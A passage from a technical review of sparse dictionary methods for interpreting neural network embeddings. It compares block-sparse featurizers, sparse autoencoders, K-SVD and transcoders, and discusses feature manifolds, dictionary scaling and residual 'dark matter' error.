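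Two researchers at Columbia University made a fairer comparison by letting the SAE combine atoms after training. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, used 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them straight and half curved, with four active at a time. Two automatic methods grouped SAE atoms according to how they fired:

| Method | Features occur independently | Some features occur together |
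|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, first grouping method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, second grouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When the features were independent, the better grouping method closed about 70% of the gap, so the SAE had captured much of the structure, but in scattered pieces. Grouping worked less well when features occurred together, because it sometimes merged different features.

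Blocks do not fully solve the problem, but their failures come from training rather than from a limit on what blocks can represent. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some features still split across two blocks, even with as many blocks as features. Yet across ten training runs with different seeds, every feature ended up in a single block at least once. A new selection rule, which stops overlapping blocks from firing together, raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. In another experiment, with blocks of different sizes, they calculated that a better assignment of features to blocks would lower the loss, but training did not find it.

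This bears on the limit that Valentin and colleagues suggested because a dictionary of G blocks of b atoms, with k blocks active, is also an ordinary dictionary of Gb atoms with at most kb active. K-SVD allows every code that a block method can produce, and many others. At the same number of atoms and coefficients, the best block-sparse dictionary therefore cannot reconstruct embeddings more accurately than the best ordinary one. If a block method reconstructed them better than K-SVD in practice, that would mean K-SVD had not reached its minimum reconstruction error.

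Blocks have the advantage of ruling out most combinations of active atoms. With 8,192 blocks of three atoms and 16 blocks active, naming the active blocks takes about 164 bits, while naming 48 active atoms out of 24,576 takes about 497. Fel and colleagues compared methods by the total bits needed to describe embeddings from the vision model DINOv3, which also include the bits for the coefficients, the remaining error and the dictionary. Blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than those from an SAE. However, they counted the SAE's bits as if all sets of atoms were equally likely, so a scheme that exploited which atoms fire together would narrow the gap.

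DINOv3 also seems to have multidimensional features. Even in blocks of 16 atoms, the coefficients had an effective dimension of only about three on average. In an older vision model, InceptionV1, one block responded to curves at every orientation, while individual neurons and SAE latents each covered a narrow range of angles.

This is good evidence that single directions are the wrong unit for some visual concepts, but weaker evidence about Gemma. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would not suit language directly. The Llama results show that manifolds exist in that model, but not that blocks recover them better.

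### Can manifolds use up the dictionary?

If an SAE keeps dividing a common manifold into smaller pieces, a wider dictionary may spend its extra latents on that manifold instead of finding new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as allocating N latents among features. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving it n latents leaves a loss proportional to n^−β.

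The outcome depends on whether rare features become rarer faster than extra latents stop helping with common ones. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents recover only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, 100 million latents recovered just 3 million features. A dictionary could then seem to have recovered every feature when most remained undiscovered.

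The evidence that this happens in practice is weak. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point had the same strength. When strength varied, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned the compact solution, with one positive and one negative atom for each axis. Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against the problem.

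Their estimate of α also seems to be mistaken. They found that the firing rates of SAE latents on Gemma fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula sets the exponent to −(1 + α), which would make α negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. Taken at face value, the measurement suggests the harmless case, but it is a poor guide because a latent that covers only part of a feature fires less often than the feature itself.

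If atoms divide up a small manifold, neighbouring atoms should also point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such atoms in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to another latent, but in the one SAE they inspected, these close neighbours were dead. They found more such pairs in InceptionV1, though these may just be duplicates. They leave open whether SAEs divide up manifolds in this way.

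The calculation also changes for K-SVD, which fixes the number of active atoms and has no L1 penalty. In the earlier circle example, with one atom active at a time, 12 atoms lose an average of 2.3% of the squared length and 24 lose 0.6%. Doubling the atoms cuts the loss by a factor of four, so β is about 2, and additional atoms soon reduce the loss more when used for rarer features than for the circle. On a surface with D dimensions, β would be roughly 2/D, so only manifolds with many dimensions could take up a large share of the dictionary.

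### The error that remains

Even very wide SAEs leave part of each embedding unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) studies this remainder, now known as "dark matter". *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes it as containing features that the latents do not capture. That is a hypothesis, since an error can also come from poor coefficients for features the dictionary already has.

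Michaud and colleagues suggest that SAEs may miss structure because there are an enormous number of very rare features, or because SAEs are built on wrong assumptions about how the model represents things. In the first case, the error should keep shrinking as the dictionary grows, but in the second, some error could remain however large the dictionary gets.

Suppose the unexplained variance is 0.30, 0.25 and 0.225 at three widths, each four times the last. If the improvement keeps halving, the unexplained variance will approach a floor of 0.20. If it instead followed a simple power law toward zero, the third value would be 0.208. The two third values differ by less than 0.02, so researchers need many widths and well-trained SAEs to distinguish a floor from a power law toward zero.

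An error floor could come from the encoder or too few active atoms, as well as from a limit on sparse dictionaries. To check the first two causes, researchers could recode the same embeddings with matching pursuit, then retrain with a larger k. They could also compare the error vectors that K-SVD and an SAE leave for each embedding. If the vectors were nearly the same, a shared assumption or too few active atoms would be a likely cause. If they differed, each method would have captured something the other missed.

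The remainder may also matter more for some tasks than others. Fel and colleagues rounded the values in DINOv3 embeddings increasingly coarsely. Classification and segmentation hardly worsened until about 20% of the variance was lost, while depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. An SAE distributes its error differently from rounding and may omit a rare feature entirely, so an SAE with the same overall error could harm a particular task much more.

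### Transcoders solve a different problem

A transcoder looks much like an SAE, but it predicts the output of a network component from that component's input. The usual target is an MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Paulo and colleagues also tested skip transcoders, which add an ordinary linear map from the input:

output ≈ D · TopK(Ey + b) + Wy + c,

where y is the MLP's input and W is the linear map.

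Skip transcoders and SAEs were trained on several language models, using 8 billion tokens for each. On Gemma-2-2B, the skip transcoder and the SAE each had 131,072 latents, with 32 active. A language model's descriptions of the skip transcoder's latents scored 84.6% on one test and 79.6% on another, compared with 80.5% and 75.8% for descriptions of the SAE's latents. Replacing the MLP with the skip transcoder raised Gemma-2-2B's prediction loss by 0.53%, while replacing the MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction raised it by 1.60%.

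The linear map seems to account for the improvement in loss. On Pythia-160M, transcoders without it had more interpretable latents than SAEs but increased the model's loss more. With 32 active latents, the increase was 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for SAEs.

A better score on this task is weak evidence of how well a sparse code can reconstruct an embedding. Suppose the MLP multiplied its input by a fixed matrix. A skip transcoder could copy that matrix into W and predict the output perfectly with no active latents. This would describe the layer's computation, but the output would be no easier to write as a sum of a few atoms.

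Paulo and colleagues say that transcoders "merely change the objective" and do not make training more efficient. Transcoders scored similarly to SAEs on sparse probing and showed absorption just as often. A transcoder may well be the better choice for someone who wants to know what a layer computes.
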